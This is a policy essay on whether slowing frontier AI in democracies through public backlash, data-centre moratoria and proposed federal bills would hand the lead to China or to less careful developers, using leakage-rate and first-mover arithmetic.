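# Does public backlash that slows AI in democracies hand the lead to rivals and less careful developers?

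## The claim that slowing AI at home moves it elsewhere

Organised public opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) has grown in the United States and Europe. Opponents vote against the industry's allies, protest, boycott products, campaign for local bans on data centres, and press companies and legislators to hold the technology back. If this backlash succeeds, it may cause a slowdown, meaning that frontier AI (the most capable general models and the work of building their successors) would advance less quickly than it otherwise would. Critics reply that a slowdown in one democracy would not make the world safer and would leave AI development less cautious, because the work would continue in China, in less careful companies or in countries with weaker rules.

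That reply became a stock answer in Washington in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN's Jake Tapper that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium on AI "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). President Trump's version was "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026, citing Reuters).

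Johnson also said that the companies could regulate themselves and that "if they want to slow it down, they should". This is in tension with his objection, because the American lead, the number of months by which the best American models are ahead of China's, shrinks by the same amount whether Congress or a board of directors orders the slowdown. The main difference is that a company can reverse its decision faster than Congress can repeal a law.

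Amodei shares Johnson's premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that declining to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He proposes pacing, the companies' word for a deliberate slowdown that lets safety work keep up, but concedes, as Kumari reports, that the American lead limits how far democracies can go on their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build AI first. An Anthropic policy paper describes the present task of the United States and its allies as largely to "avoid squandering our advantage". Johnson and Amodei agree that a lead exists and that losing it would be dangerous, but disagree about how much of it the United States can safely give up.

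### Where the work would go, and how

Politicians most often warn that AI development would move to a rival state. Their main fear in that case is that an authoritarian government with the strongest models could dominate other countries.

Less careful companies in the same country are a separate worry. If conscience or public pressure restrains one developer, its competitors can take its customers, contracts and researchers. Amodei founded Anthropic partly on this reasoning. He writes that a company that builds carefully and leads others to imitate it can leave the world at less risk than it would be without that company. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which is a drawback of the strategy.

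Development could also move to places with weaker rules, which need not be hostile and may host the same company that met resistance at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as good as the most competent people at most cognitive tasks) in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But the number of programmes is weak evidence of capacity, because frontier work needs the computing power of many thousands of specialised chips, and few of those countries have that much.

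Which remedy could work depends on where AI development moves. A federal law that binds every American company would stop careless ones from profiting when a careful one holds back, but it would not bind developers in China. A treaty with China would not bind a third country that had not signed, so development could still move there.

People who make the argument also run together three ways in which a slowdown could fail.

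Relocation means that the same activity moves, as when a company that cannot build a data centre in one state puts the same chips in another state or abroad. Several state and local governments have considered or passed moratoria on data centres. Researchers can check for relocation by looking for the same project elsewhere.

Replacement means that an activity ends in one place and somebody else expands to fill the gap, as when a developer withdraws from a market and a competitor serves the buyers. Nothing has moved, so detecting replacement requires showing that the competitor grew more than it would have anyway, which is harder than detecting a move.

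If the leader slows, a rival can narrow the gap without doing anything differently. Johnson's "lose our edge" is a claim of this kind. It could be true even if no chips, engineers or customers left the United States, so evidence that data centres stayed put does not refute it. A shrinking lead also does not show that any work went abroad.

How fast a rival catches up depends partly on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in the slipstream of the one in front. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and buy similar training material for less. If American companies slowed down, Chinese laboratories would get less of this help. The article concludes that an American slowdown would shrink the lead less than people commonly assume.

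The size of the slowdown matters just as much. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of the concrete measures that safety advocates request at perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, and points out that most people who want a complete pause want it to bind China too. The estimate is a reply to critics of safety regulation, and it does not show what would happen if voters who simply do not want data centres near them blocked them across much of the country.

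### The leakage rate

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When a country taxes carbon, its steel and cement makers may lose sales to foreign producers who pay no tax, and its lower demand for fuel may make fuel cheaper for everyone else. Emissions then rise abroad, which economists call leakage. The leakage rate is the rise abroad divided by the cut at home. At a rate of 20 per cent, a country that cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes raises emissions elsewhere by 20 tonnes, so global emissions fall by 80 tonnes.

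*Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) pooled 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 studies. Typical estimates ran from 5 to 25 per cent, with a mean of 14, when there was no charge on the carbon content of imports. With such a charge, they ran from minus 5 to 15 per cent, with a mean of 6. (A negative rate means that other countries' emissions fall as well.) These figures come from economic models, most of which simulate policies in advance. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) examined trade flows after the European Union introduced its carbon market and found no evidence of leakage. However, this was a mild test, because emission permits were cheap in those years and manufacturers received many of them free.

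The 14 per cent figure should not be applied to AI. A model is a file or an online service, so customs officers can't assess it at the border as they might a shipment of steel, which pushes leakage up. But foreign steelworks often have spare furnaces, while advanced chips are in short supply and governments restrict their sale, which pushes leakage down. The slipstream effect could even make the rate negative, if foreign developers slow down because they have less to copy.

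The biggest difference from carbon leakage is that a month of frontier AI work may be far more dangerous when some developers do it than when others do. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so any leakage rate below 100 per cent leaves the climate better off. For AI, one has to multiply the leakage rate by the relative riskiness of the recipient, which is the risk a unit of work creates there divided by the risk it would have created at home.

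Suppose a slowdown prevents work that carried 100 units of risk. If a share L of that work moves to a developer who is k times as risky, it carries 100 × L × k units there, so total risk rises only if L × k is greater than 1. If the new developer is twice as risky, the break-even leakage rate is 50 per cent. At 30 per cent leakage, 60 units come back and risk falls by 40 per cent. At 60 per cent, 120 units come back and risk rises by 20 per cent. These changes are percentages of the prevented work's risk. The table applies the same calculation to other cases. Its numbers are illustrative, and only the 14 per cent column is drawn from evidence, in the carbon studies.

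| Riskiness of the recipient, relative to home | 14% leakage | 30% leakage | 60% leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −86% | −70% | −40% |
| Twice as risky | −72% | −40% | +20% |
| Four times as risky | −44% | +20% | +140% |

At the mean leakage rate for carbon, the recipient would have to be more than seven times as risky for the slowdown to do net harm. But leaks to several destinations add up, so a slowdown can fail even when no single leak would be enough to make it fail. Suppose 20 per cent of the work went to a rival state three times as risky, 15 per cent to domestic companies twice as risky and 10 per cent to a lax jurisdiction 1.2 times as risky. Multiplying each share by its relative risk and adding the results gives 1.02, just above the break-even point of 1.

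People disagree about k at least as much as about L. Someone who fears Chinese power above all will set k high for China. Someone who mainly fears accidents with the most capable systems might set it below 1 for any developer several months behind, because that developer's models can do less. A rival's intentions also affect k. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, observes that China's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Work that leaked into factory automation would carry much less risk than work that leaked into a race for the frontier. But governments can change their plans, and Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race may itself push China into one.

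### If only the first developer matters

The break-even sum adds up AI work, weighted by who does it, as if risk accumulated like carbon emissions. Many people who worry about frontier AI instead expect a threshold, perhaps the point at which AI systems can improve themselves without human help, that gives the first developer to reach it an advantage nobody else can overcome. In that case, the risk depends on who gets there first and how careful they are, and hardly at all on the total amount of work.

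The leakage rate can therefore overstate or understate the risk of losing the lead. If a careful developer is twelve months ahead of a careless one, slowing the careful developer by six months keeps it ahead and gives it six more months for safety work, even if much activity leaks to third parties. A fifteen-month slowdown would put the careless developer ahead, even if no activity leaks.

Because the lead is uncertain, slowing down is a gamble. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the careful developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it gets there first, that a slowdown would cut this to 6 per cent, and that the rival's chance is 20 per cent. The slowdown is worth making as long as the chance that it lets the rival get there first is below about 29 per cent. At that level, the 14 extra points of risk from the rival add about 4 points to the 6 per cent on average,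 which brings the overall risk back to 10 per cent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this picture to argue for racing in 2024. He wrote that a healthy lead would allow the United States to "cash in" part of it for safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes both that China would not attack before the United States got there and that Washington would choose to spend the lead on safety, in which they say the Trump administration has shown little interest. They add that racing raises the leader's own risk, because it takes time and money away from safety research and tempts officials to accept gambles they would otherwise refuse. The 10 per cent in the bet above therefore grows as the race gets tighter.

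Having many developers creates a further problem, even if all of them mean well. When any one of several actors can take a step that affects everybody, the actor who most underestimates the danger decides for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of five developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 per cent. With ten developers it is 65 per cent.

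Critics of a slowdown can cite this result, since restraint by one of five developers lowers the figure only from 41 to 34 per cent. The result does not support racing, though, because speeding up a careful developer does not make the others more careful. The curse also weakens when fewer actors can take the step, and few can for now because frontier compute is expensive.

### Who has made the argument

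The warning that restraint at home helps China predates current AI models. In 2017, when China's State Council announced that the country would lead the world in AI by 2030, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in public funding to keep up. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, adds that one official concluded the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

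Facebook used the argument against regulators. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, records that a photographer caught Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's chief operating officer, said that while Americans worried about the power of their own technology companies, Chinese ones were "not going to be broken up". In 2021 an industry lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that antitrust bills would endanger national security, and twelve former security officials made a similar case in a letter. *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations that were linked to the large technology companies or received money from them.

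AI companies and investors then applied the same reasoning to AI safety law. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests before powerful models are released, would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its comments on the federal AI Action Plan, including as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

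By 2026, advocates were applying the argument to the backlash itself. Doug Kelly, head of the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propaganda was meant "to convince Americans to stop building data centers".

Companies have used the contest with China to argue for opposite policies, so the contest alone does not show which policy is right. Anthropic has cited it as a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling them.

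Advocates of a slowdown have interests as well. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Qi quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who sees the calls for a slowdown as a trick by those in the lead: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Chinese state media have an obvious interest in publishing that view. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

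Someone with a stake in a claim can still be right, so the claim has to be checked. Part of Sandberg's claim has held up, since Beijing has not dismantled its largest companies. But the idea that Chinese firms are free from scrutiny has proved wrong. The AI Now Institute points out that Chinese regulators soon took a much harder line on antitrust with Alibaba and Tencent. Andreessen Horowitz would have had the same commercial reason to fight SB 1047 whether the leakage rate was 5 per cent or 95, so its campaign is not evidence for either figure.

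## Data-centre bans in the United States, 2025–2026

A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a city. People who live near one may help pay for its power lines through their electricity bills, share their water supply with its cooling system and hear its generators. Complaints like these, more than fear of AI itself, started the disputes that by late 2026 had led several American states to stop approving new data centres.

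### From council meetings to state pauses

Local opposition rarely stopped data-centre projects before 2025. Heatmap Pro, the research service of the climate news site Heatmap, found two cancellations after local opposition in 2023 and six in 2024. It found at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), and Introl's *The $64 Billion Backlash* places 21 of those in the second half of the year.

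In February 2026 the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, voted unanimously to block a proposed data centre less than two weeks after residents learned of it. More than 300 people had packed into a room built for 80, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). The building would have covered 27,000 square feet, far less than the campuses used to train frontier models, so blocking it had almost no effect on frontier AI.

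People blame data centres for higher bills because a utility that builds a substation for one can spread the cost over all its customers. In ITPro's *The great data center backlash threatens to disrupt the future*, energy consultant Arif Gasilov said that everyone pays the higher bills, while the local government gets the tax revenue and a few skilled workers get the jobs. Water use causes similar resentment. A Meta data centre in Newton County, Georgia, uses 10 per cent of the county's supply.

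By October 2026 more than 300 cities, towns and counties, including more than half of Maryland's 24 counties, had imposed bans or moratoria on data centres. State legislators filed over 300 data-centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and moratorium proposals appeared in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of the first statewide ban, according to *Q1 2026* (2026) by Data Center Watch, which tracks the disputes.

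New York was the first state to impose a ban. In July Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed Executive Order 62, which suspends state permits for any data centre drawing 50 megawatts (MW) or more. Semafor reports that the suspension lasts one year.

Companies plan to build more data centres in Texas than in any other state. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused grid approvals for data centres of 75 MW or more in August and halted environmental permits in September, while the state audited the projects. In one week of September, the governors of New Hampshire, Connecticut and Oregon also announced pauses or refusals.

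### The elections of 3 November

On 3 November voters in ten states sided against data centres in all but one of 41 local ballot measures, according to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio on promises to pause or restrain the industry. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott after pledging a moratorium on all approvals until the legislature passes protective laws. Keisha Lance Bottoms promised an executive order pausing construction in Georgia, and Amy Acton has called for a conditional moratorium in Ohio.

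Democrats also took both chambers of Congress. Two days after the vote, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a national data-centre moratorium. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona had already asked for more, including a pause on advanced AI development. On 11 November Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, put "MORATORIUM on data centers" on a list of things his party should do before it lost control of the Senate. He did not explain why, but a hostile columnist at Townhall (2026) guessed that he wanted to repair the party's image or answer worries about the cost of living.

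On 17 November a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the moratorium bill that Sanders had introduced in March. The group included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that sets the terms for bringing bills to the House floor (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). McGovern accused the White House of being asleep at the switch on AI, while Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy prices, the grid and pollution. The coalition behind a freeze may shrink once bargaining starts, because politicians who mainly want lower energy bills could accept a rule that makes data centres cover their own costs, which would not satisfy those who fear the technology.

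### What the two federal bills would do

S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would ban building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the country, including work already under way. The bill covers any site that runs or develops AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 MW that can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or that uses liquid cooling. Because the definition includes equipment such as server racks, the ban on upgrading would probably stop owners from replacing old chips with better ones.

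The freeze has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it:

- Federal officials would have to approve AI products before release.
- Policies would have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public.
- New data centres could not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs.
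- Affected communities could reject a site.

Some of these conditions would be hard to meet, and a Congress that disliked one of them could leave the freeze in place by failing to agree. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

The second bill targets the models themselves. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody could develop or deploy such a system. The first half of that definition is broad. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats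 ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A regulator who accepted his claim might conclude that the ban covered a product already on sale.

The bill would also pause advanced AI until a new federal department had issued safety rules. The details come from Live Trading News' *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026), a polemic against both bills. The pause would cover every system trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, and would forbid further training, modification or fine-tuning. Read literally, this would stop developers from retraining a model to remove a dangerous fault until the department issued its rules. People who recklessly broke the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their charters and intellectual property.

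Live Trading News objects that a threshold of this kind bans "a number, not a capability". That is true, and the bill tells the department to adjust the number each year as training becomes more efficient. But an inspector can estimate the number before a training run begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. S. 4214 went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced its House companion, H.R. 9442, in June. That bill is pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and had 20 Democratic co-sponsors by November. The superintelligence bill (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) had not received a hearing or vote by then. All of these bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to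 reintroduce them. Even then, President Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A national freeze before 2029 would therefore need many more Republicans to join Hawley.

### How much building opposition has stopped

Calculating a leakage rate requires knowing how much activity a restriction prevented, which the best-known figures do not measure. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, adds up the announced value of projects that local opposition has "blocked or delayed". It counted 48 such projects worth $156 billion in 2025 (Fortune, 2026) and at least 75 worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter it counted 45, worth $68 billion, which TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) describes as more than half of the large projects the group began tracking in that period.

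A delayed project may still open. Data Center Watch's first report, on the period to March 2025, counted $64 billion of projects as blocked or delayed, but Introl's breakdown shows that opponents had fully blocked only $18 billion of that. The other $46 billion was delayed. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began weeks after residents voted against it.

Two narrower counts for the third quarter include only cancellations. The research firm Relae found 16, worth $64 billion, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. McLaren (2026) writes in *Data center cancellations double* that local governments formally denied seven of the projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap Pro's total for the same three months was about $130 billion, roughly twice Relae's, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations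 Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Who counted | What they counted | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 or more | about $130bn |
| April–June | Data Center Watch, via TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68bn |
| July–September | Relae, via McLaren | Cancelled | 16 | $64bn |
| July–September | Heatmap Pro, via Random Lengths News | Cancelled | not given | about $130bn |
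| January–September | Heatmap Pro, via Random Lengths News | Cancelled | not given | $260bn or more |

Heatmap's researchers worked from public records and financial information. They think their total is too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment. The total also leaves out some of the projects stalled by the Texas and New York pauses. The researchers found that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were cancelled. That share is higher than in Data Center Watch's first report, suggesting that opposition has become more effective.

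Even $260 billion is hard to compare with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend on data centres and AI in 2026, because a project's announced value usually covers several years. Developers also tend to abandon projects before spending much on them. The Uptime Institute (2026) found that cancellations in early 2026 came during land purchase, zoning and planning, before any investment in physical infrastructure. Some of the projects might have failed anyway. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein judged only about 35 per cent of the planned American pipeline credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026), which also attributes the industry's troubles to rising borrowing costs.

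Projects that already have approval are still growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records in its October update that power at Anthropic's Lake Mariner site in New York, where the permit suspension was already in force, rose from 42 to 210 MW. That month Epoch also raised its figure for OpenAI's site at Abilene in Texas, which also has a pause, from 421 to 618 MW. *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*, published in October by the market research firm Industrial Info Resources, found that the moratoria were real but "not the whole story".

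Community opposition is only one cause of data-centre delays. In February the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of the 140 data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 would be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as causes alongside community opposition. Sightline had found only nine outright cancellations by then (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). More than a quarter of the projects due in 2025 had also been late, before most of the current bans existed.

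### The effect on computing power in 2027 and 2028

Most of the cancelled projects would have opened years later, so any shortage caused by the backlash should appear from 2027 onwards. Goldman Sachs expects American data centres to need 66 gigawatts (GW) of power in 2027, up from 31 GW in 2025. According to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, the bank expects only about 60 per cent of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on time, and about 50 per cent of that planned for 2028. These forecasts include every cause of delay, so it is unknown how much of the shortfall is due to opposition.

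A ban in Texas would affect more planned capacity than a ban in any other state. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Live Trading News, estimates that Texas will have nearly 30 per cent of the American capacity due in 2028. Wells Fargo estimates that every 10 per cent cut in planned Texas capacity would reduce large technology companies' AI infrastructure spending by 1.6 per cent. If that ratio held for larger cuts, losing half the planned capacity would reduce spending by 8 per cent. Goldman calculates that from January, 45 per cent of planned American capacity will be in states led by Democrats who favour new or longer moratoria, but it expects the moratoria to be short.

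Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has argued that a one-year moratorium in a single state would delay AI progress by hours. Nicholas Nadeau, a technology executive, summarised the reasoning for ITPro, saying that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, while new data centres add only about a quarter to capacity, and that companies rebuild blocked projects elsewhere.

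His result depends on how large the state is. If efficiency triples each year and capacity grows by 25 per cent, effective computing power grows 3.75-fold. A one-year halt in a state with 1 per cent of the new capacity would then delay progress by about 13 hours. The delay would be about 17 days in a state with 30 per cent, such as Texas, and about two months for each year of a national halt. If capacity instead grew by 46 per cent a year, as Goldman's forecast implies, a one-year halt would delay progress by three and a half weeks in Texas and three months nationally. These estimates are too high if companies rebuild in other states or abroad, but too low if researchers need plentiful chips to find the efficiency gains, which seems likely.

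They also assume that companies cut all their computing equally. A building ban limits computing for both training frontier models and answering customers' questions. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the moratorium as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity", but companies would choose which computing to cut. A laboratory whose value depends on having the best model might protect its training runs and ration customers' access or charge them more. The ban would then hurt ordinary users and do little to improve safety at the frontier or shrink the American lead there. If companies protected their revenue instead, frontier work would slow more, increasing both the safety benefit and the risk of losing the lead.

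### Whether a freeze would be a gift to Beijing

Critics of the moratoria point to how fast China builds. A column on Freedom Bunker (2026) puts Chinese data-centre capacity at 32 GW at the end of 2025, rising to 40 GW a year later and above 60 GW by 2030. Chinese builders can finish a 100 MW site in under twelve months, compared with about 24 in the United States. China also added 430 GW of wind and solar power and 78 GW of coal power in 2025. Its industry ministry reports that computing capacity for AI grew by 146 per cent in a year. On this view, China is limited mainly by its access to advanced chips and the United States by power and politics, so a moratorium tightens the constraint that the United States controls.

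Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race". A month later he told the Center for Strategic and International Studies that China had twice as much energy as the United States. Nvidia sells the chips that fill American data centres, so Huang has a direct interest in their construction. To his credit, he also said that America was generations ahead on chips, which weakens his warning.

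The power figures are a poor guide to AI capacity because a gigawatt of data centre can hold very different amounts of AI hardware. China's 32 GW at the end of 2025 was about the same as Goldman's figure of 31 GW for American data centres that year, though one figure is capacity and the other is demand. Yet according to the same column, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

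American companies acquired 78 per cent of the world's new compute in the first half of 2026. Had they bought only half as much, they would still have acquired more than the rest of the world combined. A short freeze in several states would therefore leave the United States far ahead. A national freeze with no end date is a more serious threat, because American capacity would stop growing while China's continued to grow. Huawei, which Nvidia's chief executive says has largely won China's AI chip market, would make up for its weaker chips by using more of them, and China has abundant electricity to run them.

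Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, disputes that building without opposition is an advantage. She points to Beijing's Eastern Data, Western Computing project, launched in 2022, which moved computing to western provinces with cheap land and energy. Many valuable uses of AI, including chatbots and financial services, need fast responses and so can't run in distant places. Wind and solar power were intermittent, and storage was expensive. Local governments subsidised new sites anyway, and many of the sites now operate well below capacity. She argues that local opposition forces American developers to show who will use a building and what happens if demand falls short.

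This is a good answer to anyone who judges the AI race by how much each country builds. It is less convincing as a defence of the bans, because residents object to noise and bills and have no particular reason to stop the projects with the weakest demand. A half-empty data centre can also fill up later if China obtains more chips. Zhang concedes that opposition could go too far and leave the United States without enough computing capacity.

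Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, shares the critics' concern about China. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, he calls AI's unpopularity strategically risky and a draconian pause politically unsustainable. But he argues that Washington's reluctance to regulate is self-defeating, because it lets anger build until a crisis produces hasty laws. He would deny China American chips and models, and use the security this brings to regulate at home.

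### Who is behind the opposition

Some supporters of the industry, such as Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, blame Beijing for the protests, citing Chinese state media coverage of data centres and energy costs. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that experts found the idea far-fetched. Samm Sacks, a scholar of US–China technology policy, said that Chinese state media usually exploit arguments already under way in the United States and were probably "riding that wave". This is an informed opinion, and nobody has measured the coverage's effect. But foreign propaganda is a weak explanation for 843 opposition groups in 49 states, many of them formed to fight one nearby building.

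Others suspect that American money is behind the opposition. Jefferson Public Radio mentions commentators who accuse national environmental groups of funding campaigns that appear spontaneous, and a Utah developer who claimed that opponents arrived by bus. Outside money could help explain how opponents organise, but it would not explain the poll results.

In August Heatmap Pro and Embold Research found that 75 per cent of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home, whereas opinion had been about evenly split a year earlier. Gallup found that seven in ten were opposed. In an exit poll on 3 November, 76 per cent said they would oppose one in their community, and 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Views of AI in general are milder. McGuire cites figures showing 26 per cent of voters positive and 46 per cent negative.

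None of the questions reported from these polls mentions China, so the polls do not show how many people would accept a nearby data centre, or support a national freeze, if they believed that blocking data centres would help Beijing. Money does seem to matter, since a Politico poll cited by the Uptime Institute found that support for a local data centre would halve if it added $10 to monthly energy bills.

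Politicians have already tried to resolve that grievance without stopping construction. Almost half of the states have approved tariffs that make large users pay for their own grid upgrades. In July the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 52 to 0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require regulators to do the same nationwide. The White House asked companies and governors to sign a ratepayer pledge, but Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* described the pledge as too little and too late for most voters.

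## Where blocked data centres go

When residents block a data centre, the developer can try the next town, another state, federal land or another country. It can also wait, or give up. A ban shifts construction elsewhere only if the developer, or a competitor serving the same customers, succeeds in building there.

### What became of the blocked projects

One of the largest cancelled projects is the Digital Gateway, a 22-million-square-foot complex in Prince William County, Virginia. A state appeals court voided the county's rezoning of the land in a dispute over public notice, and the developer QTS ended the project in July (All Virginia News, *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future*, 2026). In nearby Loudoun County, Amazon gave up four planned data centres and will turn most of the 122-acre site over to housing and other uses (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon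 bows to local backlash over AI data centers*). A developer near Atlanta also switched to housing (WSB-TV, *Developer abandons data center plan in metro Atlanta city*, 2026). In East Texas, Diode Ventures withdrew a project and blamed Governor Abbott's tougher line on rural data centres (Huff, *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash*, 2026).

In these cases, it is much easier to trace what became of the land than what became of the computing. QTS builds data centres for other companies, and a customer that loses one building can rent space in another. Amazon can order more servers for a site it already owns without announcing that they replace anything. The lack of a named replacement is therefore weak evidence that the capacity disappeared.

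Two projects are known to have changed location after a local refusal. Boulder City, Nevada, voted against a data centre on city land, so the developer, Townsite Solar 2, turned to nearby federal land where it already had permission for a solar farm. In June the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) amended that permission to allow an 80-acre data centre instead. In *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (2026), written for a conservation group, Groetzinger calls this an "end run around the community". An Interior Department judge froze the approval in September, and the BLM has since asked to reconsider it, so the developer does not currently have permission to build there.

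The other case is in Inkster, Michigan, where the city council declined to vote on a plan to convert an empty warehouse into a data centre. CBS News' *Inkster tables data center request, company drops development in response* reports that the company said the project would proceed in a neighbouring municipality, which it did not name. The $75 million project was far too small to matter to frontier AI.

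Neither project left the United States, and no American developer is publicly known to have moved one abroad because a community refused it. Sean Caricola, whose firm helps companies set up in Asia, said in Sunnucks' *Advantage China?* that "nobody is leaving America" while the chips, capital and customers are there. He would profit if developers left, which makes this more credible. But he added that every developer now needs a Plan B, "and the Plan B is Asia".

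### Federal land

Local zoning rules may not apply to data centres on federal land. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Interior Department to identify sites for them. *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), published by the partisan outlet American Journal News, describes the policy as partly a way around state and local opposition. Bureau of Land Management records list at least 17 proposed campuses. Together with 13 related projects such as power lines, they would cover more than 24,000 acres in Arizona, Idaho, Nevada, Oregon, Utah and Wyoming, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium*. Acreage is not a reliable measure of power capacity, so it is unclear how much blocked capacity these sites could absorb.

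Most of the proposals may be unrelated to refusals. Of the six states, only Oregon had a governor who joined September's wave of pauses and refusals, and large, empty sites attract developers anyway.

The legal basis is also shaky. The Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 lists the purposes for which the BLM can grant a right-of-way, such as pipelines, roads and power lines, but does not mention data centres. Groetzinger argues that the agency would have to rely on a clause about other facilities "in the public interest", which no court has applied to a project of this type.

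A bill from Democratic Representative Maxine Dexter, H.R. 11002, would ban commercial data centres on land run by the Interior Department or the Forest Service unless Congress authorised them. It would not cover projects on other federal property. TechRadar's *'Public lands belong in public hands'* describes such projects, including ones at an Energy Department nuclear enrichment site in Kentucky and on Army land in Texas and Utah.

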